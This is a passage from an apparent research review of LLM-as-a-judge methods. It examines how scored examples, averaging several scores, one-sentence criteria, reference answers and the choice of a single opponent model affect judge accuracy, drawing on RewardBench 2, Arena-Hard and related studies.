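With one score per answer, every variant did a little better than no example, and the bad example alone did best. Showing both examples gave a result between those for the good and bad examples alone, so this experiment doesn't support using the balanced sets that worked best in interview scoring.

These differences are small compared with the noise. Each single-score accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±2.1 points, while the bad example gained 2.1 points over no example and 1.4 over the good one. Overlapping intervals don't settle the matter, though, because every condition used nearly the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive. Its margin of error would be roughly

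$$1.96\sqrt{c/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, here about 1,730, and $c$ is the share on which the judge was right in one condition and wrong in the other. Lail doesn't report $c$. By this formula, the 2.1-point gain would be significant if $c$ were below about 20%, but the 1.4-point difference only if it were below about 9%. Many results probably did change, since a fifth of the questions ended in a tie without an example and a single point could break it. The bad example's lead over the good one is therefore probably noise, and its lead over no example is borderline. For comparison, changing only the temperature moved accuracy between 71% and 73%.

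The bad example also didn't lead in every category. It did better than the good one on factual accuracy, relevance and safety, but worse on mathematics (65.6% against 67.8%) and formatting (32.5% against 34.4%), though only by three or four questions in each.

Lail guesses that the bad example helped more because a judge can more easily tell an answer apart from one it knows to be bad, but the experiment doesn't test this. The control, an example from another category, worked exactly as well as a good example from the same category. This casts some doubt on the idea that examples help by teaching the judge about the kind of question at hand.

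### Averaging eight scores

Averaging eight GPT-5.4 scores per answer raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, far more than any example did. Adding examples to this method made no clear difference. Lail describes all the variants as within 0.2 points of the result without an example. Accuracy with the good example was 0.5 points lower, but that difference is well within the noise.

A toy case shows why averaging helps. Suppose a judge gives a correct answer an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 7 otherwise, and gives a wrong answer an 8 with probability 0.4 and a 7 otherwise. With one score each, the correct answer wins 36% of the time, ties 48% and loses 16%. With the mean of eight scores each, it wins 72% of the time, ties 14% and loses 14%. The judge's scoring probabilities are the same in both cases, but single whole-number scores obscure its slight tendency to score the correct answer higher.

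Similarly, ties on RewardBench 2 fell from 353 to 77. If the original 353 were all ties for first place, they accounted for most of the judge's roughly 490 errors with single scores. The number of questions on which a wrong answer won outright rose from about 136 to 243, because some former ties became losses for the correct answer.

Lail attributes the examples' gains to steadier single scores, which averaging achieves much better by itself. This fits the results, because an example that improved the judge's underlying preference for correct answers should have kept its advantage after averaging. But the single-score gains were so small that there may have been little to explain.

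Averaging raised accuracy even at temperature 0, from 72.5% to 77.1%, so GPT-5.4's scores evidently still varied between calls at that setting. Averaging just three scores per answer gave most of the benefit, with 78.4% accuracy at the default temperature of 1.

### A one-sentence criterion

The other change that helped was telling the judge, in one sentence, what to focus on. For mathematics, for example, the judge had to consider whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. Lail wrote one such criterion for each category and committed them to the project's public code before running any experiments, so the wording could not have been chosen to fit the results.

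| Judge and prompt | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| with a bad example | 73.8% | 1.5 |
| with a criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, mean of eight | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| with a criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, mean of eight | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| with a criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |

Unlike the examples, the criterion still added about two points after averaging. In the toy case, averaging only reveals which answer the judge prefers. If the judge prefers the wrong one, perhaps because it is longer or more detailed, averaging eight scores will make it repeat that mistake more reliably. A criterion that puts correctness above detail can change the preference itself. The largest gain was in mathematics, from 61.2% to 73.2% with single scores, although that category has only 183 questions. Formatting, the hardest category, gained nothing until Lail also averaged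 the scores.

Lail already knew each question's category, so the criterion specified which kind of flaw separated the four answers. A teacher marking one kind of essay has the same advantage, but a company checking a chatbot's answers to mixed questions may not.

Adding a bad example alongside the criterion didn't improve accuracy. With eight scores averaged per answer, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 81.5% to 79.2% for GPT-5.4 mini. These drops are small enough to be noise, but without a gain there is no reason to pay for the longer prompt. GPT-5.4 mini with a criterion and eight scores per answer was also cheaper and nearly eight points more accurate than GPT-5.4 with a bad example and a single score.

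### Shifts that a ranking test can't detect

RewardBench 2 only measures whether the judge ranks the correct answer first, so it can't detect a shift common to all four scores. The experiment doesn't show whether the good example raised scores, lowered them or did neither. Even strong assimilation or contrast could have left accuracy unchanged. A shift would affect accuracy mainly by changing ties at the top of the scale. A judge that gives two answers a 10 might separate them if it were slightly harsher. The bad example could have helped in this way, but Lail reports neither the average scores nor the number of ties for each example. It may be possible to check this with the published data.

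As with the news summaries, performance here is measured by ranking, which doesn't improve when an example only makes a judge less generous overall. This may be one reason an example mattered less here than in interview scoring.

### Reasoning instead of examples

Lail switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) had compared that kind of reasoning with in-context examples, using three small open Qwen 3 models. The models chose between two answers to each question in the original RewardBench, with every pair shown in both orders. Some prompts included three, five or seven example pairs with the correct verdicts.

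For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, seven examples raised average accuracy by 4.5 points and took 8.16 times as much computation. Reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.82 times as much. The two smaller models gained about 4 points from seven examples and 10 from reasoning. Examples take so much computation because the judge reprocesses them with every new pair, though a system that stores its computation for a fixed set of examples would use less.

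Using a rubric, or written marking guide, was efficient here too. It improved the 4-billion-parameter model's average by about 4.9 points, slightly more than seven examples did, for 1.3 times the computation.

Safety was the exception. Seven examples beat reasoning in all three models. In the largest, examples scored 91.7%, reasoning 87.7%, and the rubric 95.3%. Jayarao and colleagues attribute the rubric's success to the nature of the task. Whether a chatbot should refuse a request depends on a policy, and a judge can't work out an unfamiliar policy by thinking harder. Examples may help for the same reason, since they show when someone else thought a chatbot should refuse.

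In this comparison, Jayarao and colleagues added examples only to judges that weren't reasoning, so their results don't show whether a reasoning judge would also benefit from examples. They also didn't vary the quality of the examples. Each example pair contained a better and a worse answer, so every set was somewhat mixed.

### Dozens or hundreds of examples

If a few examples do little, more might do better. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, when prompts long enough for hundreds of examples were still new. GPT-4o, then a leading model, rated another model's solutions to school maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings on the full test set differed between two rounds of scoring.

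The team then tested GPT-4o on 200 problems with increasing numbers of scored examples in the prompt, drawing a new random set of examples for almost every problem. GPT-4o had written the examples' ratings and explanations itself, without seeing any examples. Its scores became more consistent as the number of scored examples grew. Adding problems and solutions without ratings made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the grading.

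But consistency is a weak test, since a judge that copied the same score every time would pass. To measure quality, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o compare evaluations written with and without examples, showing each pair in both orders, and it increasingly preferred those written with examples. GPT-4o supplied the examples, served as the judge under test and judged the outcome. The study used no human grades and didn't check the ratings against the problems' known answers.

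Consistency stopped improving at 256 and 512 examples, although GPT-4o's preference for the resulting evaluations continued to grow. The study shows that many examples can make scores from a model of that period more repeatable, but it is poor evidence that they make scores more accurate.

### Examples and the models of 2026

A much broader test on recent models found little overall benefit from examples. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, ran 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. They asked whether a model could replace one of three human annotators without lowering the group's agreement too much. Writing $R_h$ for the agreement among three humans and $R_m$ for the agreement after the replacement, both corrected for chance, a model passes if the data support

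$$R_m + 0.1(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

with 95% confidence. The added term allows disagreement to grow by up to 10%.

Without examples, models passed in 37.3% of the 201 model-dataset combinations. They passed in 35.3% with five random examples, and in the same share when asked for step-by-step reasoning. A majority vote over the three kinds of prompt did best, at 41.3%, which is consistent with the benefit Lail found from averaging.

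The overall figure combines opposite effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with examples and 13 without, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna passed on five of 17 with examples and seven without. The larger GPT-5.6 Terra passed on seven with or without examples. These counts are small, and on several datasets the humans barely agreed with one another, so a pass there means little.

Models can also improve without raising the pass rate. On Loneliness, a text dataset where human agreement was 0.90, examples brought all 11 models closer to the humans, but the standard was so high that none passed. Examples raised agreement from 0.32 to 0.59 when GPT-5.6 Terra replaced a human, and from 0.57 to 0.69 when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. On SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, examples slightly lowered agreement for all five of the Gemini and GPT models.

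The Loneliness annotators may have shared a convention that the models didn't know and could partly learn from examples, much as with the safety policies in the 2025 study. This is only a guess, but if it is right, examples are most likely to be worth including when human graders agree closely with one another but a judge given only written instructions disagrees with them.

Omar and colleagues tested zero to 15 examples on five datasets and found that using more than three to five made little difference in most cases. More reasoning helped the three Gemini models slightly on average, but made results worse in several cases. Many of these datasets involve taste or judgment, where reasoning may help less than it does on the math and coding questions in RewardBench.

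The examples in this test were drawn at random, so they would tend to follow each dataset's mix of grades. The results don't show how five examples that all had top marks would affect Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6.

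## A reference answer to the same question, with a score attached

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by researchers at Ant Group, provides the strongest evidence against always mixing weak examples with strong ones. The LLM judges in the study agreed best with human graders when the prompt contained one excellent answer. Weaker answers generally helped less or reduced agreement.

The work was prompted by a scored example that shifted a financial-advice judge's scores for unrelated responses. The experiments instead used reference answers, each with a score attached, so the judge saw a number as well as a model answer.

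### Five judges and references worth 1 to 5

The judges were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B, all now old. They scored other models' responses from 1 to 5, at temperature 0, using a rubric that described each score. Two of the benchmarks, BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses to 695 tasks) and FLASK (2,001 responses to 200 prompts), also had human scores for comparison.

The team started with an ordinary prompt that had no reference answer, then changed one part at a time. They reordered the rubric, replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer with its score.

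The full-mark references came with the benchmarks. For FLASK, the team also needed references worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, so they had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o take turns writing an answer to fit the rubric's description of a given score and reviewing whether it fit. If it didn't, the models started again. References worth 5 and 4 therefore differ in origin as well as quality, so style or length could explain some of the difference between their effects.

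### Flip rate and mean absolute deviation

The flip rate is the share of items whose score changes when only the prompt changes. Mean absolute deviation is the average size of the change, counting unchanged scores as zero. If $s_i$ is the score of item $i$ with the original prompt and $s_i'$ its score with the new one, then over $n$ items

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_i' \neq s_i] \qquad \text{mean absolute deviation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i' - s_i|$$

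where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the scores differ and 0 if they don't. Suppose a judge scores five answers with its original prompt and with two new ones.

| | Scores for the five answers | Average distance from the human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | |
| Original prompt | 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 | 1.4 |
| First new prompt | 5, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 0.8 |
| Second new prompt | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.0 |

Each new prompt changes two of the five scores, one by one point and the other by two, so both prompts have a flip rate of 40% and a mean absolute deviation of 0.6. But the first prompt corrects two of the judge's mistakes, while the second makes its scores useless. Flip rate and mean absolute deviation measure how sensitive a judge is to its prompt, not whether a change did harm.

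### Many changed scores, better agreement

Adding a reference answer with full marks changed 35% to 49% of the scores, more than most other prompt changes. It also gave the best or nearly the best correlation with human scores. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human graders rose from about 0.57 to 0.60 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.55 to 0.63 on FLASK. The figures with a reference come from a majority vote over three runs, so voting may explain some of the gain. Changing the rubric order or the score symbols moved GPT-4o's correlation by less than 0.03.

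The team also compared the judges with GPT-4.1, using its scores as a second standard. Those comparisons are less useful here because GPT-4.1 was given the full-mark references when scoring. A judge given the same references therefore has an unfair advantage.

On FLASK, the judges' agreement with the humans tended to rise with the score of the reference. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral usually did better with a reference of any score than with none, but the two Qwen judges improved only with references scored 4 or 5. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges also tended to give scores close to the reference's score when that score was 1 to 4. This is assimilation, much like the effect of the 79 in translation grading.

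Without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the FLASK responses, far more than the human graders did. Adding a reference answer scored 5 reduced this excess, whereas assimilation alone would have produced more 5s. A high flip rate is therefore compatible with better agreement, because the original scores were inaccurate and many of the changes were probably corrections.

### Information about the answer, information about the scale

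This result seems to contradict the interview experiment, in which three strong examples worked worse than three weak ones or a balanced set. One possible explanation is that a judge may lack information about what a good answer to the question contains, or only about how strictly to mark.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of the first problem. Someone wanted to know how much it typically costs to build an extra storey on a home, and an AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge shown only this reply flagged no errors in any of three runs. When also shown the passages, the judge identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. No graded answer to a different question could have exposed that error.

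A full-mark reference gives the judge information about the question, while a scored example from another question mainly conveys the scale. If so, scored examples may need to cover several levels, since one score doesn't define a scale, but a reference answer mainly has to be correct. A weak reference gives the judge wrong or incomplete content to compare with.

The best support for the information part comes from references without scores. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had 11 open models choose the better of two responses, using references written by GPT-4o. Average agreement with human choices rose from 73.7% without a reference to 79.1% with one. The gain can't come from explaining a numerical scale or providing a score to copy, because pairwise choices involve no scores. But the prompt also described the reference as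 correct and explained in detail how to use it. Simpler prompts that just included the reference raised agreement by only about two points.

References also raised accuracy when the judges gave scores from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues counted a judge as correct if it gave a higher score to the response that humans preferred. The open models improved from 67.8% to 73.6%, and the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rose from 80.0% to 81.7%.

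If references work by supplying information, a judge should gain little from an answer it could have written itself. GPT-4o gained less than a point in pairwise choices, from 86.8% to 87.6%, when it used its own references. On a set of deliberately difficult questions, its accuracy was 85.4% with no reference, 86.8% with its own references and 88.4% after humans had corrected them. These differences are small but in the expected direction.

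### Results that don't fit so neatly

Other results from the same paper are harder to explain this way. Llama 3.1 70B judged better with references from either of two much smaller models, improving from 80.3% to 85.0% with one and 83.4% with the other. A smaller model's reference will sometimes contain facts the larger model lacks, but probably not often enough to explain gains this large. Perhaps any reasonable reference helps, even without new facts, because it gives the judge something definite to compare answers with.

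Contrast could also explain the Ant Group scores. An excellent reference could make ordinary responses look worse, and this alone would have made DeepSeek-V3 score them lower. Stricter scoring could also have improved the correlation by breaking ties at the top of the scale, so the gain doesn't prove that the judge learned anything about the question.

The interview experiment is a more serious difficulty. Its examples appear to have been other applicants' answers to the same question, so they should have carried information too, yet the strong ones helped least. The kind of question may matter. There is no fact to check when an applicant explains how to comfort a grieving friend, and one excellent answer is little help in judging whether a different one is also good. The measures also differ, as they did between the interviews and the news summaries. Weak examples that only made a generous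 judge stricter could improve the interview study's QWK but not the Ant Group team's correlations.

The distinction between information and scale explains part of the conflict. How much an example reveals about the answer being judged matters more than whether it answers the same question.

### An experiment that would separate the two

In the Ant Group experiment, the quality of the reference and the number attached to it always changed together. A reference worth 2 had weaker content than one worth 5, and it also put a 2 in the prompt. To separate their effects, researchers could have the same judge score the same answers under these conditions:

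| In the prompt | Information about the question | Information about the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer to the same question, no score | Yes | Little |
| The same answer, labeled 5 | Yes | Yes |
| The same answer, labeled 2 | Yes | Misleading |
| Excellent answer to another question, labeled 5 | Little | Yes |

If the benefit comes from information, the judge should rank the answers well in the first two conditions and do little better in the fourth than with no example. If the judge mainly needs the scale, the second and fourth should have similar results. The third tests how the numeral itself affects the scores, because its text is identical to that of the first two. The comparison would have to include average scores as well as correlations, since a numeral could lower every score without changing the order.

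The translation experiment by Finkelstein and colleagues came close to comparing the second and fourth conditions. Rated examples for the same sentence worked better than rated examples that were mostly for other sentences. This is good evidence, at least for translation, that an example's content matters beyond showing the judge how the scale is used. But the examples had a range of ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that a full-mark reference alone is best.

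### When a reference answer misleads a judge

The benefit of a reference depends on how many different answers would be acceptable. Kumar and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. On questions with a single answer, a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919.

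On news summaries, a correct reference summary didn't help the judge. Balanced accuracy was 0.552 with the reference alone and 0.565 with neither the reference nor the article. Showing the reference with the original article was worse than showing the article alone, and removed 82% of the article's benefit to precision, the share of the errors the judge flags that are real. Two good summaries can select different facts, and the judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

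This makes it risky to extend the Ant Group recommendation to essays. A full-mark essay shows one way to argue a case, and a judge that treats it as the correct answer could mark down a pupil who argues well for the opposite view. A reference for a physics calculation is much less likely to cause this problem.

A judge may also not follow its reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark answers by the reference provided. If the reference named the wrong footballer, an answer naming that footballer should have passed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random answers of the same type, about the 50% expected from guessing. The judges often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference because both contradicted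 what the models had learned.

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any test. Reasoning also seemed to help Qwen3-30B, an open model, which lost 49.3 points of accuracy on SciQ in its ordinary version and 13.8 in its reasoning version. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its SciQ loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points. The loss was 49.2 points with added examples and 34.1 with a firmer instruction.

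These conflicts were artificial, and rejecting a false reference may be what the user would want. It is more worrying if a judge rejects a correct reference because it has learned something false. Lee and colleagues looked at questions that each judge had answered differently from the original reference. On these, the judge was about as accurate with the original reference as when its own answer replaced it. So the judges seem to resist references mainly when the references contradict facts they have learned well. They are most likely to reject a correct reference when a well-known fact has recently changed and their training data has the old version.

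Having the judge write its own reference creates the opposite risk. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges answered each question first, then used their answer as a reference for grading others. This made them much better at catching wrong answers when their own was right, but they graded worse than before when it was wrong, because they could mark down a correct answer for disagreeing with theirs.

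### A strong and a weak reference together

The Ant Group team showed each judge only one reference at a time, so their results are evidence against replacing a full-mark reference with a weaker one. They don't show what would happen if a judge saw both.

Adding more good references doesn't always improve accuracy. Shi and colleagues put three references in one prompt and asked the open models to consider their overall similarity to each response. Accuracy on four datasets averaged 76.2%, compared with 77.0% for a similar prompt with one reference and 78.2% for the best single-reference prompt. Using each reference in a separate call and taking a majority vote did slightly better, at 78.9%. Judges may be less accurate when they have to combine several acceptable answers at once, and including a deliberately bad one could make this worse.

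Alongside a strong reference, a weak one could still show the judge a common mistake and how many points to deduct for it. For the question about the moon's phases, a reference labeled 5 would explain that we see different amounts of the moon's sunlit half, and one labeled 2 might blame the Earth's shadow. But the 2 could also lower the scores of correct answers, as the low-scoring references did with three of the five judges, and including the 5 might not prevent that.

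## Comparing every answer with one strong or weak opponent

An excellent text can be a good reference answer but a poor opponent for comparisons, because almost every candidate loses to it. Some benchmarks still compare every model with a single strong model.

Benchmarks use a single opponent mainly to save money. Comparing every pair among $M$ models takes $M(M-1)/2$ pairings, which is 231 for 22 models. If one of the 22 serves as the opponent for all the others, 21 pairings are enough, and each new model adds one more.

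Two popular chatbot benchmarks compare every model with a single opponent. Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), originally compared each model with an early version of GPT-4 on 500 difficult prompts. The judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, so evaluating a model took 1,000 judgments and cost about $20. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes and improves AlpacaEval, which uses 805 simpler instructions and scores each model by its win rate against a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo.

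### Twenty-two opponents

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of opponent matters. They used 22 models, most from 2024 and 2025, and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, which cover programming, mathematics, logic puzzles and creative writing. Five open models served as judges: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 8B. Each judge compared all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, which made 866,250 comparisons across the five judges.

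The team then used each model in turn as the only opponent and ranked the models by their results against it. They compared each ranking with the same judge's ranking from all pairs, and with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, as in the news-summary experiment. The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

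| Opponent | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Tau with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

Agreement with the all-pairs ranking was highest when the opponent was a middling model such as Gemma 3 27B. It was lowest when the opponent was the strongest model, o3, or a weak one such as Llama 4 Maverick. A tau of 0.957 means that about 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order, and a tau of 0.818 means that about 21 were.

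According to the paper's summary, using the worst opponent instead of the best lowered the five judges' correlation with the human ranking by up to 0.30 and with the all-pairs ranking by up to 0.19. The detailed results include a larger gap for GPT-OSS 120B, whose correlation with its own all-pairs ranking was 0.948 with the best opponents and 0.662 with o3. The choice of judge mattered about as much as the choice of opponent. When the judges compared all pairs, their correlations with the human ranking ranged from 0.333 to 0.514.

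The evidence against very strong opponents is more consistent than the evidence against weak ones. Using o3 as the opponent gave the worst agreement with both rankings for all five judges. Llama 4 Maverick was a poor opponent for DeepSeek-V3 but better than average for both GPT-OSS judges, though those judges may have ranked it higher than DeepSeek-V3 did. The human ranking is also a noisy standard. DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking had a tau of only 0.495 with it, and several single opponents produced rankings with a higher tau.

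On AlpacaEval, a weak opponent distorted the ranking more than a strong one did. This repeat of the test used 11 older models, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Using Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B as the opponent gave the closest match to the all-pairs ranking, with a tau of 0.964. Tau was 0.782 with a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo and 0.600 with Falcon 40B, a weak early model.

But a very strong opponent doesn't always ruin a ranking. AlpacaEval's opponent topped its leaderboard in March 2024, but after Dubois and colleagues corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's. The 38 models in that comparison probably differed so much in quality that even an inefficient test could put most of them in order.

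### The information in one comparison

Comparisons are most informative when the result is uncertain. The Bradley–Terry model, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to turn wins into rankings, makes this precise. It gives each model a strength, $\theta$, and the probability that a candidate $i$ beats an opponent $j$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The information that one comparison gives about the gap $\theta_i - \theta_j$ is the square of how fast $p$ changes with the gap, divided by the variance of the result. In this model the rate of change and the variance both equal $p(1-p)$, so the information is

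$$\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one comparison gives about the gap in strength between two sides is the product of their win probabilities. This product is 0.25 when each side wins half the time and 0.0475 when one side wins 95% of the time, so the lopsided matchup needs about five times as many comparisons to measure the gap as precisely.

For example, suppose two candidates differ slightly in strength, and each meets the same opponent on 500 prompts. Against an opponent halfway between them, they win 55% and 45% of the time. The difference of 10 points is about three times its standard error, which is 3.1 points if the results are independent. Against a much stronger opponent, they might win 7.3% and 5%. The standard error shrinks to 1.5 points, but the difference shrinks more, to 2.3 points, and could easily be due to chance.

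AlpacaEval had this problem at the bottom of its leaderboard. Before the length correction, the last five models had win rates between 1.8% and 3.5%, a difference of about 14 wins over 805 instructions.

The number of candidates that beat the opponent determines how many pairs of candidates a single prompt can separate. If 10 of 20 candidates win, the prompt separates each winner from each loser, which is 100 of the 190 possible pairs. If only one wins, it separates 19 pairs, and if none win, it separates no pairs.

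That last case was the usual one with o3 as the opponent, because o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues called a sample informative if two models got different verdicts against the same opponent on the same prompt. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 45% of samples were informative when o3 was the opponent, and 61% when it was o3 Mini, the best opponent by this measure. These figures overstate how useful o3 was as an opponent, because they count a slight loss and a clear loss as different verdicts, while the rankings treated both simply as losses.

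### How many prompts a ranking needs

Even with a well-chosen opponent, many prompts don't help to distinguish two models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The test ignores prompts on which both models get the same verdict.

| Better model's share of the differing verdicts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as opponent | Total with o3 as opponent |
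|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard-v2.0's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60–40 advantage with either opponent, but not a 55–45 advantage. A test that also uses the size of each win needs fewer prompts. With an average opponent, it reduces the number needed to detect a 55–45 advantage from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than the benchmark has.

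The team therefore recommends avoiding a shared opponent where possible. With three models, comparing all pairs takes no more judgments than comparing each with an outside opponent. For testing whether a new method improves on an old one, the old one is the natural opponent. For a full leaderboard, they suggest using existing rankings to rule out the strongest and weakest models as opponents, then checking the choice of opponent on a small sample. In their tests, 10 prompts and at least three candidate models were enough to estimate fairly well which opponents were informative (the correlation with the full results was at least 0.865). They also recommend reporting the share of informative samples with the results.

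Whether an opponent is middling depends on the models being ranked. If all the candidates are excellent, a middling opponent must be excellent too. If a benchmark keeps the same opponent for years, nearly every new model will eventually beat that opponent.

### Judges that contradict themselves

Lost information probably explains only part of o3's poor performance. The share of informative samples explained 59% of the variation in how well the 22 opponents reproduced DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking. If too little information were the only problem, adding prompts should have helped o3 catch up, but its correlation with the human ranking stayed far below the average opponent's as the sample grew to 750 prompts.

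One possible reason is that a judge can prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. Rankings then depend on the opponent even with unlimited data. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models on AlpacaEval's instructions, using each model in turn as the opponent. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. Some of the changes in position may be noise between closely matched models.

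This could be a reason to avoid middling opponents, because judges are most often inconsistent when the models are similar. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were contradictory on 8.45% of instructions for three similar models, compared with 3.98% for three clearly different ones.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) is more reassuring. Six small judges compared pairs of school texts, and pairs of pupils' essays, in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little damage to a ranking, because the two texts belong near each other anyway. Across the judges, ranking accuracy correlated strongly with consistency on distant pairs (0.90) but only weakly with consistency on close ones (0.25).

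But they ranked texts using many different pairings, whereas a benchmark with one middling opponent relies on close comparisons to rank all the middling models. The formula $p(1-p)$ also assumes that an even result means equal quality. Gemma 3 4B reversed its verdict on 91% of the closest school-text pairs when the order changed, almost always because it chose whichever text came first. When both orders are counted, a judge like this gives mostly ties against a middling opponent, and those ties contain little information.

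### One middling opponent or several

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B as opponents, which ranked 2nd, 20th and 33rd of the 40 models on its leaderboard. It measured how well the results with each opponent matched Chatbot Arena's ratings for 14 models.

| Opponent | Pearson correlation, all 14 models | Pearson correlation, top 6 |
|---|---|---|
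| GPT-4 Turbo (strong) | 0.961 | 0.974 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (middling) | 0.974 | 0.985 |
| Llama 2 70B (weak) | 0.965 | 0.976 |
| Average of all three | 0.973 | 0.984 |

The middling opponent alone did as well as all three together, with a third of the comparisons. With so few models, the small differences in the table could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra opponents helped.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that adding randomly chosen opponents brought the ranking closer to the all-pairs one. This is partly guaranteed, because using all 22 as opponents is the same as comparing all pairs. Replacing the strongest opponent with a single random one raised tau from 0.82 to 0.92, a larger gain than adding opponents gave on average. Each added opponent also increased the number of comparisons, so the test doesn't show whether several opponents are better than one for the same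 number of comparisons.

The information formula suggests that whether to use one opponent or several depends on which candidates matter most. Suppose there are strong, middling and weak models, and each level beats the next one down 95% of the time. With only a middling opponent, each comparison provides 0.25 units of information about a middling candidate and 0.0475 about a strong or weak one. Splitting the same number of comparisons equally among a strong, a middling and a weak opponent lowers the average for a middling candidate to about 0.115 and raises it for a strong or weak one to about 0.100. The split therefore locates strong and weak candidates more precisely, but middling ones less precisely.

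Matching each candidate with opponents near its own level avoids much of this trade-off. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that chooses a new model's next opponent based on its results so far. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a new model needs about five opponents instead of all of them, and the tournament's rankings matched human rankings almost as well as rankings from all pairs did. Comparing all pairs improved only modestly on AlpacaEval's single opponent, raising the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964 after length correction.

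*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also uses several reference models. The judge first compares these models with one another, which shows how its preferences relate to differences in capability. It then compares each new model with all of them.

### Excellent opponents and excellent examples

These results are easy to misapply to scored examples, especially since researchers call both opponents and scored examples "anchors". Comparing every answer with an excellent opponent loses information even if the judge is perfectly fair. If ten ordinary essays each face a brilliant one, a fair judge has to record ten losses. If the brilliant essay is a scored example instead, the same judge can still give the ten essays 2s, 3s and 4s. Using only top-scoring examples does harm only if it changes how the judge grades, for example through assimilation or contrast.

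The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer medium examples. In the interview experiment, three medium examples did worse than either three low ones or one from each level.

Something like the opponent problem could still arise if a judge treated its examples as a standard every text had to meet. GPT-4o-mini seldom recommended rejection in the peer-review audit, even though the prompt with PNAS abstracts seemed likely to cause this. A model that rejected everything less impressive than those papers would reject nearly every manuscript.

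The advice to choose opponents relative to the candidates may carry over better, because it fits the hint from the interview and news-summary experiments that a weak example should resemble the weaker work the judge will see.

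## Choosing examples by similarity, diversity or clustering

To resemble the weaker work a judge will see, a weak example usually has to come from a pool of work that people have already graded. Most methods for searching such a pool compare texts and ignore grades, so they can return only top-graded examples even when they aim for variety.

### Selection methods on a small pool

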